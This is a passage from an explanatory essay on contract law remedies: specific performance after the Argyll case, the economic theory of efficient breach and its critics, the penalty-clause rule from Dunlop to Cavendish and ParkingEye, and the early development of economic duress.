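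The House of Lords unanimously restored the trial judge's decision. Lord Hoffmann explained that a court can enforce such an order only by punishing disobedience as contempt, with a fine or prison. Argyll's lease did not specify how much of the shop it had to use, what range of goods it had to stock or how much business it had to do. The landlord could therefore have returned to court repeatedly, complaining that Argyll was doing too little, and Argyll's managers would have had to run a business they wanted to close under threat of punishment. Lord Hoffmann contrasted an order to carry on an activity with an order to achieve a result. A judge can inspect a finished building once and compare it with the plans, so English courts have sometimes ordered builders to build and landlords to repair.

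Lord Hoffmann's other main objection was that an order could let the landlord extract far more money than the closure would cost it. Suppose that trading until 2014 would have cost Argyll £2 million, and that closure would have cost the landlord £500,000. With an order, the landlord could demand almost £2 million to release Argyll. Lord Hoffmann quoted a Victorian Lord Chancellor who had declined to deliver a defendant to the plaintiff "bound hand and foot" in this way. The purpose of contract law, he said, is to satisfy the expectations of the party entitled to performance, and a remedy worth more than the performance is unjust. He allowed exceptions, such as a gross breach of personal faith or a threat of non-performance used as blackmail.

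The decision is weakest on damages. The trial judge admitted that they would be difficult to assess, and they covered only the landlord's loss. The smaller shops that depended on Safeway's customers got nothing, because Argyll had made no promise to them. Lord Hoffmann answered that the shops could use Safeway's departure to argue for a lower rent.

Lord Justice Millett, dissenting in the Court of Appeal in *Co-Operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd* (1995), said that modern economic theory supported Coke. He meant the theory of efficient breach.

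### How a breach can be efficient

Suppose a seller agrees to make a machine for a price *p*, payable on delivery. It is worth *v* to the buyer, who cannot get one elsewhere, and it will cost the seller *c* to make. If the seller performs, his net cost is *c* − *p*, which is negative if he makes a profit. If he breaches, he pays expectation damages of *v* − *p*, the profit the buyer would have made. Breach is therefore cheaper exactly when *c* is greater than *v*, whatever the price.

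Suppose the price is 100 and performance is worth 130 to the buyer. The seller expected to spend 80, but his costs have risen to 150.

| What happens | Seller | Buyer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller makes the machine | −50 | +30 | −20 |
| Seller breaches and pays 30 | −30 | +30 | 0 |

The seller saves 20 by breaching. The buyer gains 30 either way, so in theory he does not care. Performance would have used 150 of materials and labour to produce something worth 130, so breach avoids wasting 20. This is an efficient breach because it leaves the parties jointly better off than performance would.

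If costs had risen only to 120, the seller would lose 20 by performing and 30 by breaching, so he would make the machine. This is again the right result, because the machine is worth more than it costs. Reliance damages, a weaker remedy, would be zero if the buyer had not yet spent anything, and the seller would walk away from a machine that was still worth making. In 1936, Lon Fuller and William Perdue could easily see why the law should repay a buyer's wasted spending, but not why it should "compensate" him for a profit he had never had. On the economic view, damages include that profit because the seller will otherwise ignore it when he decides whether to perform.

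The theory also covers a seller who gets a better offer. Suppose his costs stay at 80, he can make only one machine, and a third party offers him 150 for it. Delivering to the buyer earns him 20. Selling to the third party earns him 70, or 40 after he pays 30 in damages, so he breaches, and the machine goes to the person who values it more. If the third party offers only 120, breaching would leave him with 10, so he keeps his promise.

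Birmingham's *Breach of Contract, Damage Measures, and Economic Efficiency* (1970) introduced the theory of efficient breach, and Richard Posner's textbook *Economic Analysis of Law* made it famous two years later. By the early 1980s the theory was so well known that the Restatement tentatively endorsed it, with a warning that it neglected the moral obligation to keep promises and the cost of resolving disputes.

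Shavell (1980), in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract*, gave the theory a firmer basis by treating damages as a substitute for terms the parties did not write. If the buyer and seller had discussed every possible cost in advance, they would have agreed that the seller need not deliver if the cost went above 130, perhaps in exchange for a lower price. Contracts usually leave such terms out. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law*, gives the example of a contract whose only term is that a photographer will take pictures at a wedding on 14 March. Read literally, it requires him to turn up even if he has appendicitis. Expectation damages let a promisor depart from the literal words in roughly the cases where a fuller contract would have excused him.

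Some breaches fall outside this defence. A buyer who takes the machine, uses it and refuses to pay keeps the seller's money without moving anything to a better use, and future sellers will respond by refusing credit. An insurer that knowingly withholds payment on a valid claim does the same kind of harm. *Efficient Breach* (Klass, 2014) quotes a later edition of Posner's textbook, where he writes that "we might as well throw the book at" someone who breaks a promise merely to exploit the other side's vulnerability. Efficiency gives courts no reason to stop at ordinary damages in such cases, since no amount of this behaviour is efficient.

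### Spending too much in reliance

Expectation damages also affect the buyer's decisions. Klass supposes that a buyer can purchase equipment for $200 before the goods arrive and save $40 by starting early. There is a 20 per cent chance that the seller will breach efficiently and the equipment will be useless. On average, buying early gains 0.8 × $40 and loses 0.2 × $200, a net loss of $8, so it would be better to wait. But expectation damages would repay the $200 and the lost saving, so the buyer comes out $40 ahead whatever the seller does. The buyer therefore orders the equipment at once, with no reason to limit the risk because the seller bears it.

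Shavell proved more generally that no single measure of damages gives both the seller the right incentive to perform and the buyer the right incentive to spend in every type of contract. Lower damages would make the buyer more careful but also let the seller break promises worth keeping. *Efficient Reliance and Damage Measures for Breach of Contract* (1984) extended the analysis to parties who can bargain after a breach. Without an enforceable contract, they invested too little in preparing for the deal, because each feared the other would take the gains. Three common measures of damages all led them to invest too much.

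Over-reliance is probably smaller in practice than in these models. A buyer who spends recklessly is not fully compensated, because the law limits damages for unforeseeable and unproven losses. Damages fixed at signing would remove the problem, because they do not grow when the buyer spends more.

### Why not bargain instead?

In 1982 the contracts scholar Ian Macneil attacked the theory for assuming that a breach was needed. Suppose the court would order the seller to deliver. His costs are now 150, so he would lose 50 by obeying, while the buyer would gain only 30. If he instead pays the buyer between 30 and 50 to cancel the contract, both are better off than with delivery. If they settle on 40, nobody builds the machine, and they save the same 20 as they would through a breach. This applies the Coase theorem, which holds that if the parties can bargain easily, an entitlement ends up with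 whoever values it most, regardless of who has it at the start.

Bargaining can also repair a remedy that is too weak. If the seller's cost is 120 and he owes nothing for a breach, the buyer can offer him an extra 25 to go ahead. The seller then makes 5 and the buyer still gains 5. So the table shows that expectation damages are one way to reach the efficient result, but not that they are the only way. The choice of remedy changes who gets the money, and the remedies differ in efficiency only because using them costs something.

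Under expectation damages, the seller has to guess what the machine is worth to the buyer, and a court may later have to measure it. If he wrongly thinks it is worth 160, he expects to owe 60 in damages for a breach, so he builds it for 150 and wastes 20. A negotiated release avoids this problem because each side uses what it knows about its own position. But the buyer and seller can negotiate the release only with each other, and neither knows what terms the other would accept. They may spend much of the 20 that a release would save on lawyers, or fail to agree. Lord Hoffmann's worry about extortionate demands concerns this negotiation.

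Macneil did not think either side could win on such grounds, because, he wrote, a theorist could too easily include only the costs that suited his conclusion. Klass largely agrees, and adds that researchers have very little data to settle the question. The answer probably differs between trades. For wheat, market prices make damages easy to calculate, and buyers can get it without a court order.

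In his 1979 article *The Case for Specific Performance*, Alan Schwartz argued that damages often leave the buyer worse off than delivery would. The buyer has to pay for his own lawyer in most American cases, may have trouble proving his profit and gets nothing for annoyance. Suppose that for these reasons the seller expects to settle for 15 instead of 30. He will now breach whenever his cost is above 115, so he won't make the machine that costs 120, although it is worth 130 to the buyer. Schwartz would let buyers routinely ask for performance. He expected them to do so mostly when damages would be inadequate, since nobody wants work from a reluctant builder if he can easily hire another.

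The reply in the *Argyll* judgment is that an order to perform has drawbacks of its own, including the threat of prison. That reply is good for a supermarket with nineteen years left on its lease, but much weaker for a single delivery of goods that already exist. Schwartz himself accepted that nobody yet knew whether the gains from ordering performance more often would exceed the extra cost to the courts.

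### Is the seller doing wrong?

Many lawyers and philosophers object to the theory for reasons unrelated to the cost of bargaining. Daniel Friedmann argued in *The Efficient Breach Fallacy* (1989) that the buyer has a right to the performance itself, much as an owner has a right to his property. A man may not take his neighbour's machine and sell it to someone who wants it more, even if he compensates the neighbour for his loss. If the third party is willing to pay 150, the honest course is for the seller to deliver or to buy the right back. If the seller delivers, the buyer can resell the machine for 150 and make 50 instead of 30, whereas efficient breach gives that extra 20 to the seller who broke the promise.

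The objection is strong when somebody has made a better offer, but weaker when costs have risen, because then there is no machine for the buyer to own and no profit for the seller to hand over. Awarding the 20 to the buyer would also give the seller less reason to look for better offers, although the buyer might look for them instead. Holmes had also pointed out that, criminal law aside, even someone who wrongfully takes goods and cannot return them has to pay only their fair value. Property therefore has stronger protection than contract mainly while a court can still order its return.

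One proposed compromise would give the choice to the buyer. The seller must perform unless the buyer cancels and claims some or all of the seller's gain from not performing. If a third party offered 150, the buyer would cancel and share in the profit. If the offer were 120, the seller would gain only 20 by switching, less than the 30 the buyer makes from delivery, so the buyer would insist on the machine. This is as efficient as expectation damages, but a court would have to measure the seller's gains instead of the buyer's losses.

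Seana Shiffrin objects to the theory of efficient breach in a 2007 article, *The Divergence of Contract and Promise*. In ordinary morality, someone who promises to do something has to do it or ask to be let off. Paying the other person afterwards may make up for some of the harm, but the promise is still broken, and an apology may still be due. Shiffrin thinks the law should not depart from this understanding by treating breach as an acceptable choice. Some early advocates of the theory invited this criticism by writing that the law should "encourage" efficient breach.

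One reply, in line with the essay *Duties and damages*, is that a court can award damages without approving of the breach. Another draws on Shavell's argument about missing terms. If both parties would have agreed at signing that the seller need not deliver at a cost of 150, it is unclear that he wrongs the buyer if he pays for the loss instead of delivering. But this depends on what they would have agreed, and a seller who relies on it is judging his own case when he could telephone the buyer and ask.

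Markovits and Schwartz (the same Alan Schwartz) went further in 2011 and argued that sophisticated firms promise to perform or pay, and that the price already reflects this choice. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the seller's cost will be 150, and otherwise it will be 80. If he must always deliver, his average cost is 94. If he may pay 30 instead when the cost is high, he is better off by 20 in one case out of five, or 4 on average. Competition would push him to pass some of that saving on to the buyer, who makes a profit of 30 either way and so prefers the cheaper contract. A buyer who took the lower price and later demanded delivery would be asking for something he had not paid for.

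Klass and Shiffrin both published replies. A contract that says the seller will deliver does not say that he will deliver or pay, and firms that wanted the option to pay could easily write it in. The saving of 4 also depends on the cost of bargaining. If the parties could always negotiate a release at little cost, a strict promise to deliver would save the same 20 when costs rose. Klass objects that Markovits and Schwartz count some transaction costs without explaining why they omit others. Markovits and Schwartz's argument is strongest for large firms that trade often and have lawyers, and it does little to show what a homeowner thinks her builder has promised.

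### How people react to a breach

Several experiments bear on what people think a contractual promise means. In web questionnaires published in 2009, Tess Wilkinson-Ryan and Jonathan Baron asked volunteers to read about broken contracts and say what the party in breach should pay. The volunteers were harsher on a party who broke the contract to make a larger profit than on one who did so to avoid a loss, although the other side lost the same amount and the simple theory treats the two cases as equivalent. They evidently cared about why the promisor broke his word, as Friedmann and Shiffrin would expect. But the disputes were hypothetical, and a purchasing manager who deals with late suppliers every month may be less indignant.

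Wilkinson-Ryan followed this with *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?* (2010), which found that people were more willing to breach for profit when the contract already named the sum payable. *Economic Analysis of Contract Law from the Internal Point of View* (Columbia Law Review) offers an explanation. Some people, like Holmes's bad man, obey legal rules only to avoid sanctions. Others try to do what the law requires, so their behavior depends on what they think it requires. Someone who believes she must perform unless released may come to see paying a named sum as an alternative to performing, and feel free to choose it. Telling people that the law only requires them to perform or pay could similarly weaken their moral reasons for keeping promises.

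The article also concludes that if courts made every party in breach pay extra damages as punishment, conscientious promisors would perform even at a wasteful cost. Limiting those damages to promisors who wilfully disregard the other side's interests would deter the selfish ones, and conscientious promisors would never have to pay them.

Moral disapproval can also cost a seller money. Suppose that our seller would lose 25 in future business by breaching, because customers would hear about it. With the 30 he would owe in damages, breach would cost him 55, so he makes the machine for 150 and loses 50. Expectation damages are too high in this case because the threat of losing business already deters breach to some extent. They are too low for a seller whom nobody will ever deal with again and who expects the buyer not to sue. This is one reason Klass doubts that any single remedy could be efficient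 across all contracts.

### Where performance comes first

In France, Germany and Scotland the promisee is in principle entitled to performance, and damages are the exception. The practical difference from the common law seems to be smaller than the principle suggests, so these countries may be a poor test of whether trade needs the common-law preference for damages. Lord Hoffmann guessed in *Argyll* that the difference was smaller in practice, but admitted that he had not investigated. Lord Clyde, a Scottish judge on the panel, reserved his opinion on how such systems might approach the question.

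In a 2004 article on civil-law countries, including Denmark, Germany and France, Henrik Lando and Caspar Rose found that promisees rarely sought orders for performance, and pointed to the cost of enforcing them. This supports Schwartz's prediction that buyers would not flood the courts with demands for unwanted work. It also suggests that adopting his rule would change little. But a count of court orders can miss part of the rule's effect, since a seller who knows his buyer could get an order may deliver, or pay more for a release, without anyone going to court.

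The civil codes also limit the right to performance. Since 2016, article 1221 of the French Civil Code has barred a creditor from insisting on performance if its cost to a debtor in good faith is manifestly disproportionate to the creditor's interest in it. Section 275 of the German code lets a debtor refuse if the effort would be grossly disproportionate. Both provisions compare something like *c* with something like *v*, as the economists do, but require a much wider gap. A French seller would probably have to make a machine worth 130, or negotiate, if its costs had risen to 150, but probably not if they had risen to 1,500.

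### What the parties may choose

Parties can give up much of the usual remedy in advance. A seller can cap his liability or promise only to either deliver or pay a stated price, and courts generally enforce such terms between businesses. Contracting for a stronger remedy is harder. The parties can write that the buyer is entitled to specific performance, and American judges often give weight to such a clause, but in both England and the United States the judge still has discretion over whether to order it. Even if Argyll's lease had included such a clause, the objections about contempt and supervision would still have applied.

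The clauses firms write are some evidence of which remedy they prefer. Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller studied a large sample of contracts that American public companies had disclosed, and reported in 2015 that most did not mention specific performance. Clauses providing for it were much more common in some kinds of contract, such as mergers, where damages should be least satisfactory because a company is hard to replace and hard to value. The contracts that don't mention it are harder to interpret, because firms may be content with damages or may expect a judge to ignore a clause providing for any other remedy.

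Twitter's merger agreement with Elon Musk had such a clause. When he tried to abandon the $44 billion purchase in 2022, Twitter sued in Delaware for an order that he complete it. Musk closed the deal at the agreed price in October, before the trial. Twitter had asked the court to order a result, a single payment in exchange for shares, so a judge could have checked compliance quickly and would not have had to supervise how he ran the company afterwards.

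## From 1915: penalty clauses and the dispute over why they are void

A buyer who wants more than ordinary damages and can't count on a judge to order performance can ask the seller to agree in advance to pay a fixed sum if they break the contract. Lawyers call this sum liquidated damages. If it is excessive, they call the clause a penalty clause, and common-law courts disregard it and award only the loss the buyer can prove.

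The rule grew out of Chancery's relief against penal bonds, but judges later changed the reason for it. In the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi; ParkingEye Ltd v Beavis* (2015), Lords Neuberger and Sumption explained that Chancery had treated the penalty as security for the creditor's real claim. The common-law judges of the nineteenth century accepted that the parties meant the clause as a punishment, but thought such punishment was against public policy and refused to enforce it. They had trouble saying what the policy was, and in a case reported in 1882 Sir George Jessel said, "The ground of that doctrine I do not know."

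### Five pounds a tyre

For a century the leading case was the House of Lords' *Dunlop Pneumatic Tyre Co., Ltd. v. New Garage and Motor, Ltd* (1915), decided in July 1914 and reported the next year. Dunlop gave a garage trade discounts, and in return the garage promised not to sell Dunlop tyres to the public below the list price. It agreed to pay £5 for every tyre it sold in breach, "by way of liquidated-damages, and not as a penalty". The garage sold tyres below the list price, and a court official assessed the damages at £250, the agreed sum for fifty tyres. The Court of Appeal thought the £5 was a penalty and gave Dunlop £2 in nominal damages, but the House of Lords upheld the clause.

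Lord Dunedin's speech became the standard statement of the law. A penalty, he said, is a payment meant to frighten the promisor into performing, while liquidated damages are a genuine estimate of the loss. The court judges the clause as of the day of signing, and the parties' label is not decisive. A sum is a penalty if it is extravagant compared with the greatest loss that could conceivably follow from the breach, or if the breach is a failure to pay money and the clause requires more than the amount owed.

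He also told judges to be suspicious of a lump sum that falls due on any of several breaches, some serious and some trifling. The comedian in *Kemble v Farren* (1829) had such a clause in his contract with the Covent Garden theatre. Either side had to pay the other £1,000 for any breach, so the theatre would have owed £1,000 for failing to pay one night's wages of £3 6s 8d. The court refused to enforce it.

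Dunlop could show that price-cutting would hurt its sales network, but not how much it would lose from any one cut-price tyre. Lord Dunedin thought this counted in favour of the clause, since sensible parties are most likely to agree on a figure in advance when the loss is hard to work out.

### The legitimate interest test

Judges kept applying Lord Dunedin's list to deals it fitted badly. Talal El Makdessi sold Cavendish a controlling stake in the holding company of the largest advertising group in the Middle East, and promised not to compete with it. If he broke that promise, he would lose the last two instalments of the price, and Cavendish could buy his remaining shares at a price that left out goodwill, the value of the firm's reputation and customer relationships. He broke it, and Gough Square Chambers' *Summary of Supreme Court Judgment* (2015) puts the cost to him at about $44 million.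 Neither clause was meant to estimate Cavendish's loss, so the Court of Appeal held that both were penalties.

The other appeal concerned an £85 parking charge. Mr Beavis overstayed by 56 minutes in a retail park where signs allowed two hours' free parking and warned of the charge, which dropped to £50 for prompt payment. ParkingEye, which managed the car park, had let him park for free, so it could hardly claim to have lost £85.

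The UK Supreme Court upheld the clauses in both cases. A clause is now a penalty only if it imposes a burden on the party in breach that is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. That interest may go well beyond recovering a loss, but it does not include a wish to punish. Cavendish was buying a business that depended on Makdessi's loyalty, and the judges thought the parties knew better than a court how to price that loyalty. The shops at the retail park needed spaces to free up for new customers, and ParkingEye needed an income to run the scheme. The parking charge was in line with practice elsewhere, and the signs were clear.

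ParkingEye's own interest is an odd justification, because it lets a company charge people for breaches on the ground that its income depends on those charges. The shops' interest is a much better reason for the decision. Lord Toulson, the only dissenter, relied on consumer regulations rather than the penalty rule. He said ParkingEye had not shown that a motorist bargaining on equal terms would have agreed to the charge.

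Other countries have gone different ways.

| Law | When a court intervenes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| England | The burden is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest | Awards ordinary damages |
| United States | The sum is unreasonable in light of the expected or actual harm and the difficulty of proving it | Awards ordinary damages |
| Australia | Much as in England, but sometimes without any breach | Enforces the clause only up to the real loss |
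| Singapore | The sum is not a genuine estimate of the loss, as in *Dunlop* | Awards ordinary damages |
| France | The sum is manifestly excessive or derisory | Lowers or raises it |
| Germany | The sum is disproportionately high and the debtor asks for relief | Lowers it, unless a merchant promised it in the course of business |

The High Court of Australia held in *Andrews v ANZ* (2012) that a bank fee could be a penalty even if the customer had broken no promise. In *Paciocco v ANZ* (2016), it upheld late-payment fees of up to $35 on a credit card, although the customer's expert put the bank's costs at a few dollars. In *Denka Advantech v Seraya Energy* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal declined to follow either the English or the Australian approach, because it regards compensation as the purpose of contract remedies.

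American courts can refuse to enforce penalty clauses even against companies. Weil's *When “Liquidated Damages” Are Not*, a law firm's article, presents a 2020 decision of New York's highest court as an exception to its usual practice of holding sophisticated parties to their terms. A supermarket chain had agreed to pay Columbia University about $262,000 in instalments to get out of a lease, and to pay the remaining rent of more than $1 million if it defaulted. The court would not enforce the larger sum.

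German judges deciding whether to reduce a penalty must weigh all the creditor's legitimate interests, not only financial ones, much as English judges now do. But a German debtor loses the right to a reduction once he has paid, which would matter a great deal if software collected the penalty automatically.

### What a penalty of 70 does

Suppose again that a seller has agreed to make a machine for 100, that the machine is worth 130 to the buyer, and that the seller's costs have risen to 150. Under expectation damages, he would breach and pay the buyer 30. But now the contract requires him to pay 70 if he breaches, and the court will enforce that payment.

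| What happens | Seller | Buyer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller makes the machine | −50 | +30 | −20 |
| Seller breaches and pays 70 | −70 | +70 | 0 |
| Buyer releases the seller for 40 | −40 | +40 | 0 |

The seller makes the machine, losing 50 and wasting 20, unless the buyer releases him. The price of a release would lie between 30 and 50, as it would if a court had ordered performance. A penalty of 700 would not change this range, because the seller can always make the machine and lose 50. If the penalty were 45, he would pay it and stop, and nothing would be wasted. In general, he performs unless his costs exceed the price plus the agreed sum, so a clause for 70 leads him to waste money whenever his costs fall between 130 and 170 and the two sides fail to agree on a release.

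The table also shows that the buyer would rather the seller breach than deliver the machine. So he may be slow to approve the drawings, or hard to reach when the seller needs access to the site. Kenneth Clarkson, Roger Leroy Miller and Timothy Muris argued in 1978 that courts tend to strike down clauses that give the promisee a reason to cause a breach when he can hide his part in it.

### Insurance and credibility

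Goetz and Scott gave the fullest early case for enforcing these clauses in a 1977 article, *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle*. They first argued that the parties can negotiate a release, a point Macneil later made about orders to perform. The penalty then changes only who gets the 20 that they save. Ordinary damages give all of it to the party in breach, and Goetz and Scott saw no reason to call that fairer than an equal split. They argued that a court worried about fairness should look for fraud or pressure in the bargaining and leave the result alone.

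Their second point is about losses that courts don't compensate. Suppose the machine is really worth 170 to the buyer, because he badly wants it running for the firm's centenary, but he can prove only 130. A court would award him 30. The seller, with costs of 150, would breach, although the machine is worth more to the buyer than it costs to make. With a clause for 70, the seller would make the machine, and if he breached anyway, the buyer would get exactly what he had lost. The same clause is therefore wasteful for one buyer and right for another, and a judge who sees only the provable loss of 30 can't tell the two apart.

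The clause is in effect an insurance policy that the buyer takes out with the seller. The seller is often the best insurer, since he knows how likely a breach is and can do something to prevent it. This argument justifies a sum only up to the buyer's true loss, because a larger sum would leave the buyer better off after a breach and so would be a bet rather than insurance.

Larger sums make sense as a way to win trust, as with the unknown workshop that offered to pay 400. Posner, by then a federal judge, used this argument in the Seventh Circuit's *Lake River Corp. v. Carborundum Co.* (1985). To the usual objection that a penalty can prevent an efficient breach, he answered that the parties can weigh that possibility when they sign, and will include a penalty only if the trust it wins is worth more to them than the freedom to breach. He gave little weight to the danger that penalties drive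 firms into bankruptcy and hurt their other creditors, because the law does not generally stop businesses from taking risks. He found it odd that courts "should display parental solicitude for large corporations".

Posner then struck the clause down because, as a federal judge, he had to apply Illinois law. Carborundum made an abrasive powder, and Lake River had bought an $89,000 bagging system to pack it. Carborundum guaranteed 22,500 tons over three years, worth about $533,000 to Lake River, and promised to pay for any shortfall at the going rate. When the steel industry slumped, Carborundum sent only 12,000 tons, and Lake River claimed the remaining $241,000.

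Posner objected that the formula left out the costs Lake River saved by not bagging the rest. Lake River had expected a profit of $107,000. Under the clause it would have made $444,000 if Carborundum had withdrawn at the start, $260,000 if it had stopped after 55 per cent of the work, and $141,000 after 90 per cent. He sent the case back for the trial judge to award the unpaid price less the saved costs, which comes to about $89,000 on the opinion's figures.

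Goldberg, in *Cleaning Up Lake River*, examined the contract and the briefs and concluded that the result was wrong. The contract obliged Lake River to bag up to 400 tons a week for three years, whenever Carborundum sent them. Carborundum did not have to send any, and could use another bagger if it found a cheaper one. On this reading, the $533,000 was the price of keeping the capacity available, Lake River had done everything it promised, and the only breach was the failure to pay. Posner accepted that "take or pay" clauses, under which a gas customer pays for a minimum quantity whether or not he uses it, might be valid because the supplier incurs most of its costs beforehand. Goldberg thinks the two kinds of clause serve the same purpose. He makes a good case, and if he is right, Posner mistook a price for a penalty even though he doubted the penalty rule and knew the economics.

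### When the clause hurts a rival

The parties' consent does not justify a clause that harms someone who did not sign it. In 1987 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed how liquidated damages could cause such harm, and Landeo and Spier (2015) explain how this works in *Stipulated Damages as a Rent-Extraction Mechanism*.

Suppose a factory values a part at 1, and its present supplier, the incumbent, can make it for 1/2. A rival may appear later. Nobody yet knows the rival's cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The rival should make the part if its cost is below 1/2.

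Without a contract, a rival with a cost below 1/2 wins the order by charging just under 1/2, the lowest price the incumbent could match. If the rival's cost is higher, the incumbent charges the full 1. The factory therefore has a 50% chance of gaining 1/2 and otherwise gains nothing, so its average gain is 1/4. It will refuse any contract that gives it less.

The incumbent offers a price of 3/4, with damages of 1/2 if the factory buys elsewhere. The factory will switch only if the rival's price plus the damages is 3/4 or less, so the rival can charge at most 1/4. Only a rival with a cost below 1/4 can profit at that price. The factory spends 3/4 and gains 1/4 whether it switches or not, so it may as well sign. The incumbent sells the part three times out of four, making 1/4, and collects damages of 1/2 the other time. Its average profit is 5/16, compared with 1/4 without a contract.

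This sum is the most profitable for the incumbent. If the damages let in only rivals with costs below *x*, the incumbent makes 1/4 + *x*/2 − *x*² on average, which is highest when *x* is 1/4.

| Average gain | No contract | Contract with damages of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 8/32 | 8/32 |
| Incumbent | 8/32 | 10/32 |
| Rival | 4/32 | 1/32 |
| Together | 20/32 | 19/32 |

The rival loses 3/32, of which the incumbent gains 2/32. The remaining 1/32 is wasted because a rival with a cost between 1/4 and 1/2 stays out, although it could make the part more cheaply than the incumbent. A court would prevent this waste by limiting damages to the incumbent's actual loss, which is the price of 3/4 minus the cost of 1/2, or 1/4. Every rival with a cost below 1/2 would then enter.

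Aghion and Bolton's result is vulnerable to renegotiation. Suppose the rival's cost is 0.40. The incumbent could cut the damages from 0.50 to 0.30 and let the rival sell at 0.45. The factory would still spend 0.75, the incumbent would make 0.30 instead of 0.25, and the rival would make 0.05. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, found that the result fails when renegotiation is allowed. It holds again if the incumbent can also invest in the relationship, under certain assumptions about the rival's market power and what a court can verify. *Efficient Exclusion* (2010) gives another reason to doubt the result. If there are many possible rivals and each must spend money to enter the market, a penalty that reduces their profits makes entry less likely, and so makes the penalty less attractive to the incumbent and the factory.

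Landeo and Spier tested a version of the model in a laboratory. The buyer valued the good at 1,600, the incumbent's cost was 1,300, and the rival's was 100 three times out of four and otherwise 600. Incumbents could set damages of 100, 500 or 1,000. In theory, an incumbent who cannot renegotiate and does not know the rival's cost should choose 1,000, which shuts out a rival with the higher cost. A few did, but most asked for less. Incumbents chose the lowest figure more often when they could renegotiate, as the theory predicts, yet they still captured some of the rival's gain. When the researchers let incumbents impose the split, they chose the highest damages, so in the other rounds they probably asked for less because they expected the other players to object to an unfair split. Firms negotiating a supply contract may care less about fairness than people in an experiment.

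*Dunlop* is an awkward case in this light, because motorists bore the cost of that agreement by paying the full list price. Competition law now usually forbids manufacturers to fix their dealers' prices this way. It can also deal with contracts that keep rivals out, without touching the many penalty clauses that affect only the parties. Aghion and Bolton's model is therefore a stronger argument for scrutinising dominant suppliers than for a general rule against penalties.

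### Overconfident promisors

The older justification for voiding penalty clauses is that people agree to them because they don't expect to pay. Goetz and Scott quote Charles McCormick, a leading American writer on damages, who described promisors as beguiled by "illusions of hope". The economist Samuel Rea took up this argument in a 1984 article.

Suppose a seller thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he will breach, and the true figure is 10 per cent. The buyer offers him an extra 2 on the price if he agrees to pay 40 more than ordinary damages if he breaches. He accepts because he expects the clause to cost him 0.40 on average, but the true average is 4. Courts hold sellers to other mistakes, such as setting a price that turns out too low. A penalty differs in that it takes effect only if the seller breaches, which he has already dismissed as unlikely, so he has little reason to haggle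 over it.

This is a good argument for protecting consumers. It is much weaker for a man selling an advertising group with lawyers advising him, and weaker still for a company that signs hundreds of contracts a year and knows how often it is late. The 2015 decisions fit the argument poorly, because a driver who is sure he will be back within two hours is the kind of overconfident promisor it describes, and the driver in 2015 had to pay.

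### Drafting around the rule

The parties cannot waive the penalty rule in advance, but a good drafter can often avoid it. English judges apply it only to payments triggered by a breach, because they do not review whether the main bargain was fair.

A contract might set a price of 100 for delivery of a machine by 1 June and deduct 70 if it is late. A court can review that deduction as a penalty. If the contract instead sets a price of 30 and adds a bonus of 70 for delivery by 1 June, a late seller has broken no promise and only misses the bonus. Under both contracts the seller gets 100 if he delivers on time and 30 if he is late, so he has the same incentive to be punctual. Nitek and McIntosh (2015), in *Supreme Court rewrites English law rule on penalties*, point out that a payment conditional on performance may fall outside the rule against penalties, although a court will look at the substance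 of the term and not just its form.

An option works in a similar way. If the contract allows the seller either to deliver or to pay 70, he performs it by paying. In Makdessi's case, Lords Neuberger and Sumption treated the lost instalments as an adjustment to the price of his shares, which he earned partly by staying loyal. Barristers at Blackstone Chambers describe the other clause as a call option, a right to buy at a set price. Lords Mance and Hodge saw no reason in principle to exempt from the penalty rule clauses that withhold money or transfer property on breach. A drafter therefore can't be certain that calling a clause a price adjustment or an option will keep it outside the rule.

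*Andrews* was an attempt to close this gap in Australia, but it lets customers challenge many ordinary fees and leaves judges to decide which of them are really prices. England and Singapore have preferred a rule that is easier to apply but also easier to evade.

Deposits have their own test, which is whether the sum is a reasonable token of good faith. A buyer who pays 10 per cent on signing a contract for land normally loses it if he withdraws, whatever the seller's loss. In 1993 the Privy Council, hearing an appeal from Jamaica, ordered a seller to return a deposit of 25 per cent because it was more than a reasonable token. The buyer had to sue to get his money back, whereas under a penalty clause the promisee must sue to collect. A seller may well keep an excessive deposit simply because the buyer can't afford the lawsuit.

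## From the 1970s: promises made under threat

A person can escape a promise made because of duress, which is pressure that the law regards as illegitimate. Courts object to how the promisee got the promise, whereas they strike down penalty clauses because of the size of the sum. The doctrine of duress once covered little more than violence and imprisonment. English judges extended it to economic pressure in the 1970s, and American judges had started doing so earlier.

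### Life, liberty and goods

According to William Blackstone's *Commentaries* (1765), the standard account of English law in its day, a man could cancel a promise he had made because he was unlawfully imprisoned or feared losing his life or a limb. Fear of a beating was not enough, nor was fear that someone would burn his house or destroy his goods. Blackstone reasoned that damages could make up for those harms, but not for the loss of life or limb.

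Courts gave some help to people whose goods were at stake. In *Astley v Reynolds* (1731), a pawnbroker refused to return plate pawned for £20 unless the owner paid £10 in interest, far more than the law allowed. The owner paid, sued, and got the excess back. But in 1841 the Queen's Bench held a tenant to a written promise to pay rent he said he did not owe, although he had made it to recover goods the landlord had seized. So a victim could reclaim money he had already paid but could not escape an agreement to pay later, a distinction that is hard to justify.

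The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that even a threat to life should not release someone from a promise. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argued that where there is no common authority, a man who promises an enemy a ransom for his life must pay it, because trading money for his life is a bargain like any other. Hobbes wrote that a man who promises money to a thief must also pay "till the civil law discharge me". Since civil law normally does discharge him, the argument matters most between enemies who share no court. Hobbes had prisoners of war in mind, and a captor who expects a prisoner to refuse to pay once he is home has no reason to release him to fetch the ransom.

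### Pressure on a business

English law began to change with two shipping cases. In the first, in 1976, the companies that had hired the *Siboen* and the *Sibotre* told the owners that they would go bankrupt unless the owners cut the rate. Mr Justice Kerr accepted that commercial pressure could amount to duress, but he released the owners because the bankruptcy story was false, not because of duress. The second case, three years later, concerned the tanker *Atlantic Baron*. After a devaluation of the dollar, the Korean shipyard had demanded 10 per cent more on the remaining instalments, and the buyers paid because they had a profitable charter waiting for the ship. The judge found duress, but the buyers lost because they had waited about eight months after delivery to claim the money back.

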